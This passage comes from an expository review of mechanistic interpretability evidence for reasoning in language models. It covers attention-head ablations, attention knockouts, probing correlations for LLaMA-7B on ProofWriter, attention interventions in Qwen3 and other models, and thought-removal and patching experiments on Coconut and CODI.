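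*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how easily evidence from removing heads can weaken, using the same small GPT-2. The selected heads seemed more important for a copying task than for an arithmetic control, but this difference was hard to distinguish from the one for random heads (p = 0.078), and even harder in a rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274). The paper recommends checking that the code removes exactly what it should, using matched controls on new data, and choosing a more sensitive measure when accuracy is near its ceiling. Hou and colleagues' models started close to that ceiling, so removing the position heads could have made them less confident without changing many answers.

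### Blocking attention instead of removing heads

An attention knockout is more precise than removing a head because it blocks attention only between chosen pairs of positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes setting the mask to minus infinity for those pairs, so that the softmax redistributes their weight. In the six-token example, blocking the last token's attention to S1 in head 1 raises the start token's share from 0.50 to 0.83 and S2's from 0.05 to 0.08. Most of the blocked attention goes to the start token, which is the sink, so the head becomes nearly idle.

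A large drop in accuracy after a knockout is evidence that the model depended on the blocked links. A small drop is ambiguous, because the links may have been unimportant or other paths may have compensated for them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gives an example of such compensation in models that process images and text. When the answer position is blocked from attending to the question, it can still get the question's content from the tokens in between, which copied it in earlier layers.

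This matters for reasoning trees. In the two-layer relay, blocking the last token's direct links to S1 would change little, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model did not depend on S1. Blocking token 5 from attending to S1 in layer 1 would reveal the dependence.

### Accuracy and robustness in LLaMA-7B

Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random groups of 64 to 128 ProofWriter puzzles and computed LLaMA-7B's accuracy and both probing scores on each group. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with S_P2, the score for predicting heights, and at 0.27 with S_P1, the score for finding the useful statements. S_P2 therefore accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between groups, and S_P1 for about 7%.

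The groups overlap heavily. The 2,048 groups average 96 puzzles each, which requires about 197,000 draws, but the test set has only 36,314 puzzles of depth 0 or 1, so each puzzle appears in at least five groups on average. The overlap doesn't bias the correlation, but drawing more groups adds no new puzzles, and the large number of groups makes the result look more certain than it is.

The mix of puzzle lengths in each group is unlikely to explain the 0.71 correlation. LLaMA did better on puzzles with few statements, and both probing scores were generally higher on them, so if length were the explanation, S_P1 and S_P2 should have risen and fallen together. The correlation between them was almost exactly zero. Other kinds of difficulty could still explain the result. For example, LLaMA may attend less clearly to a confusingly worded puzzle and also answer it wrongly, without one causing the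 other.

The weak correlation between S_P1 and accuracy doesn't fit well with the view that accuracy depends on the whole tree. A model has to find the right statements before it can combine them, so both scores should correlate with accuracy. The correlation is most likely weak because S_P1 is a poor measure of whether the model found the statements, since it was only 17 for a fine-tuned model that answered every 24-statement puzzle correctly.

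To test robustness, they added a negation to one useless statement in each puzzle, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in groups with an S_P2 below 0.7 and rose by about 4% in groups with a high S_P2. They take this as evidence that a model is less easily distracted when it encodes the correct tree. The drop fits that interpretation, but the rise doesn't, because a perfectly robust model would do equally well before and after the change. A negated rule is also longer and harder to interpret than the original, so the edit may do more than add noise.

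### Changing attention in newer models

If attention weights matter for reasoning, changing them in a sensible way should change the answers. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* tested this on harder ProofWriter puzzles, which need five steps and can have the answer "unknown". The prompt labels each rule, for example "Rule14", and the model uses these labels when it writes out its reasoning. The three attention patterns described earlier for Qwen3-8B come from this kind of reasoning. For example, the copying heads copy a derived conclusion into the model's running list of known facts.

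The intervention is meant to strengthen the link between each label and the content of its rule. It selects heads whose strong weights tend to form diagonal lines, including the self-attending and copying heads, and changes their scores while the model processes the prompt. In these heads, a label can no longer attend to the text of other rules, and its scores for its own rule change by an amount based on the head's median score. However, adding the median weakens the link in any head where the median is negative.

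Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 600 ProofWriter puzzles rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, a net gain of 17 puzzles. OLMo-2 32B improved from 65.0% to 67.5%, and Phi-4 did not improve. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of nearly two points, so the gains could be partly chance. Larger Qwen3 models generally gained more.

The intervention gives some evidence that answers respond to attention weights, which readable patterns alone can't provide. But it doesn't show that the original models used the patterns found in Qwen3-8B. The researchers supplied the correct pairing of labels and rules, so the intervention gives the model information as well as redirecting its attention. In the 32-billion-parameter models, changing all the heads also improved on the baseline, so the three kinds of head explain little of the benefit there. Removing the copying heads and checking whether the model stops using its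 derived conclusions would test those heads' role more directly.

### Readable patterns without influence

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* provides a case where a clear pattern had almost no influence on the answer. The paper studies small GPT-2 models that reason through a few "thought" vectors before answering, and most of its patterns come from hidden states, not attention. Besides comparing these models with controls, it removed the thoughts altogether. Accuracy in per cent, with and without them, was:

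| Model | Following links in a graph | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Coconut with a disturbed training order | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Control with fixed thought tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

On the graph task, Coconut's thoughts gave increasing probability to the nodes that led to the target, which looks like a search. But the model answered just as well without the thoughts. On school maths, the same kind of model lost most of its accuracy without them.

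Removing the thoughts can't show whether the model used them when they were present, because without them it may solve the task another way. The paper therefore also reports patching thoughts from one prompt into a run on another. On the graph task, this recovered almost none of the original behaviour, while patching the prompt positions recovered much of it. On school maths, patching all the thoughts together had the strongest effect in Coconut and CODI.

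The graph-task thoughts could still steer the answer when pushed far outside their normal range, though they hardly affected it at their normal strength. The paper found that strongly amplifying the directions in each thought vector to which the model's loss was most sensitive changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did.
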